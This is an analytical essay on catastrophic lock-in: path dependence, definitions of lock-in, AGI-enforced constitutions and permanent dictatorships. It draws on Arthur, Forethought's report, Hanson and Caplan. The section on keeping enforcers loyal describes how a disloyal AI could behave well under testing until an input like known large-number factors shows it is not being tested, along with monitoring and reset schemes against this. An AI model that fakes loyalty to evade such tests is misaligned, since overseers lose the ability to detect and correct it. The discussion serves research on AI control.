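# Catastrophic lock-in and the assessment of long-run technological futures

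## What lock-in means and how a whole future can be judged

Catastrophic lock-in occurs when a civilisation settles, permanently or for a very long time, into a state that is bad or far worse than it could have been. Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future treat it as a danger alongside human extinction, because a civilisation can survive every war, plague and asteroid and still end up in such a state. For example, suppose a civilisation is rich and safe, has cured its diseases and settled other planets, and most of its inhabitants lead long lives that they are glad to have. But it also keeps a class of beings, one in every hundred, who suffer severely from birth to death, and nobody expects this to end.

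One question is whether such a state could become permanent, given that human institutions have so far kept changing. This is a question about causes and probabilities, and economists encountered a small version of it in the 1980s. Another question, which is ethical, is how good or bad this civilisation is as a whole, given that it contains so many good lives and a minority of terrible ones.

### Path dependence

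An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. The economist W. Brian Arthur was among the first to work this idea out in detail. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver prefers left or right. Each side of the road becomes a better choice as more drivers use it, which economists call increasing returns. At first some drivers keep left and some keep right. Then a chance event, such as a dog running into the road, puts one side ahead, and more drivers switch to it until everyone drives there. Nobody could have predicted which side it would be by studying the drivers and the roads beforehand.

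The simplest mathematical version uses an urn of coloured balls. In *History Matters*, Hand starts with one red ball and one blue, then repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of blue is 1/2 on the first draw. If that ball is blue, the urn then holds two blue balls and one red, so the chance rises to 2/3. After *r* draws of which *k* were blue, the chance of blue is (*k* + 1)/(*r* + 2). Early draws can change the proportions a lot, but their effect shrinks as the urn fills. Once it holds 700 blue balls out of 1,000, the next draw shifts the blue share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles, and chance alone determines where, since every final share is equally likely from this starting point.

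Both colours survive in that urn. For one colour to displace the other, the chance of drawing it has to rise faster than its share. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) credits Arthur and two colleagues with one of several independent discoveries of the general urn, in which the chance of drawing a colour can be any function of its current share. Hand uses an S-shaped function. When two-thirds of the balls are blue, the next ball has about an 84% chance of being blue, and the urn soon becomes almost entirely one colour.

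Arthur reached a similar result for markets. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but every sale makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer. Suppose a buyer's own preference is worth 10 units and each earlier sale adds 1. A buyer who prefers A will then choose B once B leads by more than 10 sales. Until one technology has such a lead, the gap between them rises and falls at random. Eventually the gap exceeds 10 sales, and every buyer from then on picks the leader.

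When two technologies compete under increasing returns, the winner need not be the better one, and even an observer who knew every buyer's tastes could have predicted only each technology's odds of winning. Once one is locked in, small subsidies for the other have no effect. None of this happens under diminishing returns, where a technology becomes more expensive as more people adopt it. Even under increasing returns, both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that buyers' rational expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the lock-in.

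Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the standard illustration of path dependence. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the rival Dvorak layout, and *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) also calls QWERTY's inferiority a misconception.

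### What counts as lock-in

Arthur notes that a large enough subsidy would drive the dominant technology out of a locked-in market. Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something much more durable, and they disagree about how to define it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the word when key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman study what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make permanent. They define AGI as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They discuss Ord's definition of lock-in but prefer one based on probability. Under their definition, a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes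 have any real chance afterwards.

The probabilities Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. So is the departure of many independent groups of space settlers in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently impossible, even though none of the settlers intended that.

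The two definitions can differ on whether a state is locked in when a ruler could change it but never will. Suppose that the civilisation with the suffering class has an immortal ruler with uncontested power, who could free the class with one decree but certainly never will. The state is almost impossible for the subjects to change, but easy for the ruler. Whether it is locked in under Ord's definition therefore depends on whose options count. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that this is often hard to decide, for instance when somebody has created the beings in power so that they dislike certain changes. Under the probability definition, the state is clearly locked in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill regards rulers of this kind as some of the central cases that the term "lock-in" should cover.

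The probability definition measures only how predictable a future is, so one has to ask separately how people arrived at that future and whether they can still revise it. Its proponents acknowledge this drawback. For example, a council might hastily fix its current best guess about the good society. Another society might have reflected on its values for thousands of years and still be willing to change its mind, but be unlikely to do so because it has already considered so much. A forecaster could be equally confident about both, so both count as locked in. Yet if the council was wrong, its mistake would persist, whereas the reflective society would correct a mistake that someone pointed out.

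MacAskill observes that the definition of lock-in has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. Lock-in is therefore a large amount of predictable path dependence, and a locked-in future can still change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrived, its form of government might change dramatically over the centuries, but which country won could still affect how well the long run goes. MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He argues for this at length, but the figure is a personal judgement.

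Value lock-in occurs when all actors with the power to shape the future hold values from a much narrower range than was possible before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will leave that range. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include cases that last for millions of years, even if something such as contact with aliens eventually ends them. AGI matters to their argument because they think machines could preserve and enforce a set of values without the slow changes that people bring.

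Societies have changed throughout recorded history, but they could still become locked in. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then comes to rest. This comparison shows only that change can stop. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a reason to expect that it will. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability that it has not yet done so is about 37% after 10,000 years and less than 1 in 20,000 after 100,000. The yearly chance might fall over time, perhaps to zero. They reply that if stable states that once looked possible have become permanently very unlikely, then something about the society has already stabilised.

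A locked-in state could also be good. A society might want to secure basic human rights for ever, and some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. I think such an institution would still need special mechanisms in practice, and the procedures that protect it could be largely the same ones that a tyrant would use.

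### Kinds of future

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, define a trajectory as the path that civilisation takes over the entire period in which it could continue to exist. They include civilisations run by our distant descendants or by beings that those descendants build, and they sort trajectories into four classes:

- In a status quo trajectory, civilisation continues in a form that people today would broadly recognise.
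- In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it great harm, up to and including extinction.
- In a technological transformation trajectory, breakthroughs in fields such as AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology put it on a fundamentally different course, for better or worse.
- In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth.

The classes overlap, since a technological breakthrough can lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo can last. The warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and the pace of technical and social change makes a major transformation likely long before then.

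This scheme mostly tracks whether civilisation stays level, shrinks or grows, which is a poor guide to how well anyone lives. The civilisation with the suffering class would be a technological and astronomical success, and a chart of its population would show nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that quality of life can fall below zero even though population cannot. They count an experience as negative if, other things equal, a person would rather be unconscious than have it, so a trajectory can be worse than one in which nobody exists.

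Extinction is the end of the population and of everything that might have followed. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of a civilisation's potential for a good future. A collapse would also count if the survivors never recovered, and Baum and colleagues are uncertain whether they would. They think survivors would probably redevelop agriculture if they lost it, but that the odds of redeveloping industry are roughly even, partly because the industrial revolution happened only once.

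A dystopia is a society in which life goes badly for many or all of its members. It is an existential catastrophe if it permanently closes off most of the good that could have come later, but not if it lasts for fifty years and then gives way to something better, however horrible those years are. In a merely disappointing future, people might live pleasantly for as long as civilisation lasts but achieve only a small fraction of what they could have, perhaps without ever noticing. If the shortfall is large enough, this also fits the definition of an existential catastrophe, although many people will hesitate to call it a catastrophe when nobody feels the loss.

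### Adding up a future

One way to compare such futures is the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being in it. Suppose the civilisation with the suffering class has 1,000 members, of whom 990 have lives worth +10 each and 10 have lives worth −100 each. Its total is 9,900 − 1,000 = 8,900. A smaller civilisation of 800 people, all with lives worth +10, has a total of 8,000, so the total view ranks it below the one with the suffering class. A view based on average well-being reverses this ranking (10 against 8.9), and so does a view that gives priority to the worst off.

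Suffering still counts on the total view. If each of the ten bad lives were worth −200, the total would drop to 7,900 and the ranking would reverse. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how bad extreme suffering is compared with how good an ordinary happy life is, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

The sum also relies on aggregation, which means adding up gains and losses across different individuals to compare outcomes or justify acts. No one in the example experiences the total of 8,900 units. Ten individuals have terrible lives, and the happiness that outweighs their suffering in the sum belongs to other people. Some moral theories reject or limit aggregation for this reason.

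To judge a whole trajectory, the total view also adds up well-being across time. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a version that counts welfare equally whenever it occurs, though some of them do not accept it. On this version, the duration of a locked-in state matters enormously, because even a small yearly difference in well-being adds up for as long as the state lasts. Theories that discount the future, or that value only what affects people who already exist, give duration less weight. Theories that put suffering first may regard a growing population as bad if suffering grows substantially with it.

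Under the total view, the best thing to do today also depends on what could in fact alter the long-run trajectory. If only extinction could alter it, preventing extinction would come first. If nothing done now could alter it, the best course would be to improve lives in the near term. If events in the coming decades could lock in a better or worse future for a civilisation that survives, the quality of that future would be worth working on as well as its survival.

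## A constitution enforced by machines

Suppose a coalition with most of the world's economic and military power adopts a constitution and wants it to stay in force for millions of years. One clause gives every citizen an equal vote on all major decisions. The coalition has AGI systems interpret and enforce the text. In their report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution would be technically feasible. They think AGI could remove most of the dangers that brought down past regimes: invasion, succession crises and revolt.

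Their argument has three steps. The institution has to preserve what the constitution means, act on it faithfully, and stop anything from destroying it. They assume AI of roughly human ability rather than superintelligence, and consider only technology that well-funded builders seeking stability could reasonably develop, though perhaps not until some time after the first AGI. The same methods would work for a ban on certain weapons, the supremacy of one religion, or a constitution that kept a class of beings in permanent misery.

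### Preserving what the constitution means

Written texts preserve words much better than they preserve intentions. The writers of the Bible recorded too little of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create. The clause that gives every citizen an equal vote has the same weakness. Suppose that 10,000 years after the founding, a digital citizen makes a million copies of herself the night before an election. The drafters never considered whether a copy is a citizen.

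The institution could store minds as well as words. One way is whole-brain emulation, a software model of a particular brain detailed enough to think as its owner would. The founders could leave emulations of themselves for later officials to consult about the million copies. If emulation proved too difficult, the founders could train an AGI to act as judge. They would discuss a wide variety of edge cases with it and leave it a large archive about themselves, from which it could predict their opinions.

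A stored mind is a very long string of bits, and hardware occasionally corrupts some of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit, compare them regularly and reset them all to the majority value. Suppose each copy independently has a probability *p* of flipping between one repair and the next. With three copies, the majority is wrong if two or three flip, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If *p* is 1%, this is about 3 in 10,000. With 11 copies, at least six have to flip. There are 462 ways to choose six out of 11, so the probability is roughly 462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵, or about 4 in 10 billion.

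If the institution repaired its copies once a year, a bit with 11 copies would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of going wrong at any point in a million years. Without these repairs, errors would accumulate in each copy separately, and after 100 years the majority would be wrong about a third of the time.

Real hardware is far more reliable than this. Finnveden considered a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits), using an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. A single unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies and daily repair, each bit would be very safe, but about a million of the 8 million billion would still go wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

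Finnveden then adds backups at five separate sites, in case an earthquake or a careless operator destroys one. He assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day and that somebody replaces any failed site within a day. The probability that at least one site is working at every moment for a billion years is then about 99.96%. Altogether, the institution needs 25 times the original storage. Protecting all its data this way would be a heavy burden, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of its judges, would take little extra storage. The scheme also requires a civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old machines.

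The institution also has to guard against errors in the judges' reasoning, since any step of a computation can go wrong. It could run each part of the computation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite results going back to the mathematician John von Neumann, according to which a computation of *w* steps then takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*. Lengthening a computation from a million steps to a trillion therefore only about doubles the work needed for each original step.

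These calculations assume that errors occur independently in each copy. If some event had a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting all 11 copies together, it would be over 2,000 times as dangerous as the random errors, and adding more copies would not reduce the risk. A meteorite could destroy every copy in a single data centre, so the institution would spread its copies around the world. But distance does not protect against a programming mistake present in every copy or an intruder who alters most of them.

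Error correction also preserves any mistake in the original. If the founders were wrong about which beings can suffer, their judges would still be wrong a million years later. Error correction cannot undo a change that comes from learning. If a new argument changes a judge's opinion, no hardware has failed, and the backups will record the new opinion as accurately as the old one.

### Keeping the enforcers loyal

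The second step is to build AI systems that will keep acting on the constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an AI system aligned with an institution's goals if it pursues them at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would, and if its failures are accidental. For example, an aligned police system might overlook a plot against the institution, but it would never join one.

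In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet solved the alignment problem, and that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling other people. Even so, they think a solution is likely with enough time and effort, because the institution would face a relatively easy version of the problem. AI of human ability would be enough for its purposes. Since it could ban rival AI systems, its own could be slow and expensive, and engineers could spend years studying how each one works. Small deviations from the founders' values might also be acceptable, since passing those values down through many generations of people would lose something each time too.

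This reasoning is about what people could eventually achieve. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, one of its authors stressed that aligning AI in a realistic situation with limited time still seems hard. If people fail and keep building more capable systems anyway, the report's authors expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, which would also end any attempt to have machines enforce the constitution.

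Even a system that starts out aligned might undergo value drift, which is an unplanned change over time in the goals of a person, an institution or a machine. This would be easy to prevent if engineers could keep a system's goals in a separate file. The system could then learn anything while error correction protected the file. Human values, however, seem to consist of many intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought, which experience can change. If AGI is similar, learning about the world might occasionally shift its goals.

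Goals also rely on concepts, which can change. A system that revises its concept of a citizen after encountering copied minds will apply the voting clause differently, even though the clause's wording has not changed.

The main remedy for drift is to start a fresh copy of the institution's first judge. When the case of the million copies comes up, this copy has no memory of the intervening 10,000 years and has had no opportunity to drift. Somebody must still tell it what digital people are and how elections now work, and the explanation could influence the verdict. So the institution starts many fresh copies and gives them different summaries, with the evidence in different orders. The judges discuss which summaries are fair, and then they vote.

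A majority vote among machine judges corrects errors in the same way as a majority vote among copies of a bit. If each of 11 judges had an independent 10% chance of going astray, the majority would go astray only about 3 times in 10,000. Voting removes random drift, but the judges are copies of one mind, so an argument that misleads one of them may well mislead them all.

Some staff cannot start afresh every day because their work depends on what they remember. An engineer, for example, might need years to develop a new spacecraft. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that copies with less experience, which have had less chance to drift, should supervise the engineer and approve each new design. Other systems would test copies of the staff in simulated crises.

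A disloyal system could pass these tests by behaving well until it sees something the testers cannot produce. For example, nobody knows how to factorise certain very large numbers, although anyone can check the factors once they have them. A system that received the correct factors of such a number could infer that it was not in a test. The proposed answer is to supervise the system closely whenever it receives such an input, and to develop tools that reveal its goals and beliefs from its internal computations. The report considers it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

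The institution also has to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts. One test is to give a fresh judge an accurate summary of what an experienced judge now wants. If the fresh judge is confident that acting on it would break a rule it never wanted anyone to break, the experienced judge has drifted. Another warning sign is a verdict that depends on the order of the arguments if the judges agree that the order should not matter.

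The first test would flag much moral progress as well as corruption. Even with an accurate summary of modern views on slavery or women's suffrage, many people in 1700 would have been confident that those views were a mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods can suppress all changes in values, including those that come from reflection and that many people would hopefully welcome.

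### The price of avoiding dangerous ideas

Sometimes these checks will give no clear answer. The fresh judges might keep disagreeing about the million copies, or supervisors might find that an argument changes the goals of every system that studies it. A cautious institution could then refuse to consider the argument further. It would choose a tolerable compromise, perhaps one vote for all the copies together, and build simple AI filters to keep the argument away from everyone else.

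It could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry. An incoherent set of values might then last indefinitely, because nobody would discover the incoherence. Or it could halt technological progress and social change, so that the only cases to arise were ones the founders had already considered.

Halting technology too early would prevent the institution from leaving Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and halting philosophy would remove the main way of discovering that the constitution permitted something terrible. One commenter on Forethought's report accepted that lock-in is feasible with extreme sacrifices, but asked whether anyone could achieve it with acceptable ones. The commenter argued that if the only feasible method wasted 99% of the future's potential value, this would matter more than its feasibility. The commenter also questioned whether technology could continue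 without philosophy, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely.

The same discussion describes a harder case, in which a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible and fills space with a material designed for this purpose. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that seems to yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but almost all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it. They adopt the design and begin to produce something other than pleasure, while keeping their goal in name. A majority vote would confirm the error, and a filter against bad arguments would not help unless its designers already understood the flaw.

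One of the report's authors broadly agreed. A civilisation that keeps thinking about its values cannot be sure its thinking is correct, but it can repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. He expected open-minded civilisations that cared about correctness to succeed in most cases, and was more pessimistic about those attached to their current views. He thought it a bad idea to block such arguments completely, which would require a civilisation to be "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on engineering, and none doing anything resembling ethics.

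Perhaps all institutions that pursue philosophy far enough end up acting in much the same way, whatever values they began with, which would undermine part of the claim. They might converge if there are moral truths that careful reasoners eventually discover. If they do converge, only institutions that refuse to investigate some questions could preserve a wide variety of values. That would be reassuring about thoughtful societies, but the constitution could still last if its founders had forbidden the relevant questions.

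Enforcing the constitution might harm the AI systems that do it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that some of their methods, such as frequent resets and some kinds of testing, would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. The AI systems might also be able to suffer. Designers might be able to build minds that these procedures would not harm, but an unscrupulous institution would have little reason to do so. People could then live well under the constitution while depending on a large number of AI judges and guards that suffer.

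### Surviving disasters and rivals

For the third step, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. They cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. The institution therefore has to be more resilient to natural disasters than humanity is.

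They think machines enforcing a constitution could survive natural disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years, which kills plants and then the animals that depend on them. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. Biological diseases would not infect them, and error correction would prevent almost all random copying errors that might otherwise let harmful software evolve. A large enough object could melt the Earth's surface, but asteroids much bigger than the one that killed the dinosaurs are far rarer, and future technology could probably deflect them.

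The institution could outlast life on Earth by settling a few nearby star systems, close enough for messages to arrive within a few years. More distant colonies could carry identical copies of the constitution and of a procedure for resolving disputes, in case they developed different methods and later met.

To guard against human rivals, the institution would give every essential job to loyal AGI systems, so that strikes and mutinies could not bring it down. In the most extreme version that still leaves people alive, a separate AGI would also watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost nearly $90,000 per person and $700 trillion in total each year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to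 300-fold each decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the annual cost to $7 trillion, which would be easier to afford if AGI made the world much richer.

Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could destroy or rival it, and from leaving for regions of space where they could build up their strength. Citizens could still change the law by voting. The report treats cybersecurity as the greatest uncertainty here, since one successful attack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

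None of this would protect the institution against an alien civilisation that was already more powerful when the two met. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models on which the first such meeting is probably billions of years away. The result would depend on whether attack or defence is easier across interstellar distances. If nobody can conquer occupied territory, each side could keep its own values within its borders. If conquest is possible, Finnveden et al. see no way to predict the outcome.

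In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its whole cluster by then would never meet an outsider again. It could then last until usable energy ran out, as it eventually will under the second law of thermodynamics, unless an unforeseen physical event ended everything sooner.

### How confident one can be

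Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the first and third steps, on preserving information and preventing disruption, as solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the constitution. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel and leave more time for physical events that nobody can now predict. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year society is feasible. More cautiously, they say the arguments "fairly robustly" support a probability of at least 20%.

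To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of failure from all causes below about 1 in 10 million. For a trillion years, the limit is about 1 in 10 trillion. Engineers can calculate error rates for stored bits, but nobody can calculate the risk that the views of a community of AI judges will gradually change, so the confidence levels for the second step are informed guesses.

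Forethought's report addresses whether such an institution is feasible, but does not estimate how likely anyone is to build one. Perhaps almost nobody would create one that they could not later change. Several competing powers might also persist, and one of the report's authors agreed in a discussion of it that this could prevent lock-in. However, AGI might make it easier for rivals to cooperate. Countries that distrust each other's promises could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, and give those systems the military strength to do it. They could begin with an agreement likely to last a few decades and strengthen it later, rather than decide at the outset on a constitution for a million years.

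### Hanson's doubts about stable values

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that machines would keep their values for so long. He gives his objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of the book *What We Owe the Future*, in which MacAskill argues that AGI could make values permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the review without replying to it directly, but much of their argument bears on it.

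Hanson argues that an immortal being need not have stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, and their values often change greatly. People change theirs within a lifetime. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers stability from immortality alone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely much more on the ability to restore an earlier version of a mind and test it thoroughly than on immortality. A firm cannot bring back its founder as she was on the first day and ask whether she approves of the current business plan. Firms also depend on employees with aims of their own, while the institution would begin with staff who shared its goals.

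Hanson adds that software has no natural lifespan either, yet it "consistently rots". In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he suggests that systems which adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. The more programmers build on a basic design, the harder it becomes to change, until it is easier to start again. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that Linux and Apache, two old programs that run much of the internet, have become more flexible after decades of modification. Hanson replied that such programs last because their core design still suits a stable problem. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he accepts that people can maintain a car or a building almost indefinitely by replacing its parts, but says that complex adaptive systems such as firms rarely have such replaceable parts.

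Error correction does not prevent this kind of decay, because a program can become obsolete while all its bits are intact. Resetting an AI system to its original state would remove any fragility it had acquired, but also everything it had learned. The problem is therefore more serious the more the institution's surroundings change. In a stagnant world the institution's tasks would stay the same, and by Hanson's own account of Linux, a suitable design could last a very long time. An institution that kept developing new technology would have to keep adapting, and might one day have to replace its basic design. Its old judges would then have to approve successors that worked quite differently from themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the old systems test the new ones and introduce only small improvements at a time, but this is the least certain part of their argument.

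Hanson also doubts that AGI will have values that are separable from the rest of its thinking. If he is right, the institution cannot simply protect a file of goals. But the argument does not require separable values. In the discussion of Forethought's report, one of its authors said that he had mostly imagined systems whose values were mixed up with everything else they knew, which is why the report describes so many resets, votes and supervisors. If goals were separable, most of these precautions would be unnecessary.

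Another doubt is about the assumption of dominance. Hanson can easily imagine many immortal beings competing, and he is sceptical that a single AI would rapidly outgrow everyone else and take over. But the constitution does not require a sudden takeover, since the world's major powers could establish it by agreement. The technical argument does not settle whether they would agree, which is a political question.

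Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same exception. A constitution that lasted until then would have been in force for more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed.

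## A permanent world dictatorship

Machines that could enforce a constitution could also keep one ruler or one party in power. The classic picture of permanent tyranny is George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). Three superstates divide most of the world and fight a war that none can win. In one of them, the Party watches its members through screens in their homes, rewrites old newspapers to match its current claims, and tortures dissenters until they love its leader, Big Brother, who may not exist and so may never die.

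A forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* lists four ways a ruling group can fall: a foreign power conquers it, the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or the rulers lose the confidence to govern. The Party guards against all four and also deliberately keeps people poor. In a passage that the writer David Brin (2014) reproduces, Orwell reasons that if everyone had short working hours, enough to eat and a car, wealth would no longer confer distinction and the hierarchy would collapse. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines would have less to fear from prosperity.

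Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is fiction, so it is not evidence that a permanent dictatorship could happen. *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* points out that Orwell wrongly expected British democracy not to survive the Second World War, and that many readers have come away from his book assuming that dictatorships are stable. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6* calls the nuclear truce the least plausible part of the story, because the rulers are reckless enough to start an atomic war yet sensible enough to stop when a few more bombs would finish them all. Real regimes have also been much less durable than the novel's Party. Even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely last more than a few decades, according to *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

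### How totalitarian rule has ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examines whether future totalitarian regimes could last much longer than past ones. Totalitarian governments try to remake their subjects as well as rule them. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan attributes only a small fraction of their brutality to the need to stay in power.

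Caplan (Econlib, 2005) observes that the main totalitarian regimes either ended or softened fairly soon. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Totalitarian rule hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk if it is short-lived by nature. But these regimes may have ended by luck, in which case later dictators could learn from their mistakes.

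In their report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman sort past causes of instability into four groups. One is foreign intervention, which destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. If a totalitarian state lets its future leaders learn from the outside world, they may stop believing in the regime, but if it isolates them, it falls dangerously behind its rivals.

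A world state would escape the dilemma because it would have no rivals or richer neighbours. Its subjects would also have nowhere to go, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasises. One reader of Caplan's post offered ancient Egypt as a precedent, a state that lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure to change.

AI might let one country dominate the rest. In his essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill expects that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, even a small lead could soon become decisive. Alternatively, defence might become so much easier than attack that several dictatorships could each hold their territory for ever. Even then, their human officials could still compare their own lives with those of people abroad.

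New technology has also changed which values succeed. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. AGI would probably make this instability worse at first, because inventions and shifts in power that once took decades might happen within a year. The disruption would end at technological maturity, when essentially every major technology has been invented. It might end sooner for a ruler who was already dominant and had unlimited loyal AI systems, since hardly any invention would give a powerless group enough advantage to win.

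AI would weaken internal rebellion more directly than the other causes of a dictatorship's fall. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or choose not to stop them. This could not happen if loyal machines did those jobs. Rebels can also defeat forces that stay loyal, but only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched, which a crowd and an automated army would not be.

The remaining cause is ageing and death, and researchers disagree about how much it has mattered.

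### Would an ageless dictator stay in power?

Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, so he regards any technology that helps with succession as the great technical danger. In a passage from his chapter on Econlib, he imagines a regime that uses genetic tests to keep people prone to critical thinking out of the party. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that successors tend to be milder because a dictator eliminates everyone almost as ruthless as himself, both on the way up and once in power, so only gentler people are left when he dies. North Korea may be an exception because its rulers can train their own sons.

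In 2018, Caplan gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in an interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). Sandberg had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies a ruler's chance of losing power at any given time, to databases of political leaders. When he used the model to estimate how long authoritarian rulers would stay in power if they did not age, the average rose by only four years, from about 12.

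A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of falling. The risk drops as he removes his competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. But few dictators die of natural causes. Most fall to the people around them, who have power of their own and may get tired of waiting to take over.

Sandberg does not appear to have published this analysis. Forethought's report still described the results as forthcoming in October 2023. His figure of four years is therefore supported only by a brief description in an interview, and outsiders cannot check the model.

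The two estimates are far apart, on a rough calculation. Stalin died in 1953, so an 80% chance of still being in power 65 years later implies a risk of losing it of only about 1 in 300 a year. If the risk is constant, an average rule of 16 years implies a risk of about 1 in 16 a year and less than a 2% chance of lasting another 65 years. However, by 1953 Stalin had spent about three decades getting rid of rivals, and Sandberg's model gives such a ruler a lower risk than a newcomer. Much of the disagreement could be about how far Stalin resembled the average dictator.

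The average is also a poor guide to permanent rule. An average gain of four years could mean that 100 dictators gained four years each, or that 96 gained nothing and four gained a century each. The second case would be much more worrying. A data set of ordinary dictators contains little information about the rare one who could rule for a thousand years.

Ending ageing could also make coups more likely. *Alternation through Death* notes that Andropov and Chernenko, who took over the Soviet Union at 68 and 73, ruled briefly and peacefully until they died of natural causes. An ambitious colleague has less reason to risk a plot against an old man who will soon die. If the leader could live forever, waiting would be pointless, so plots would cut into the years that leaders gained from ending ageing.

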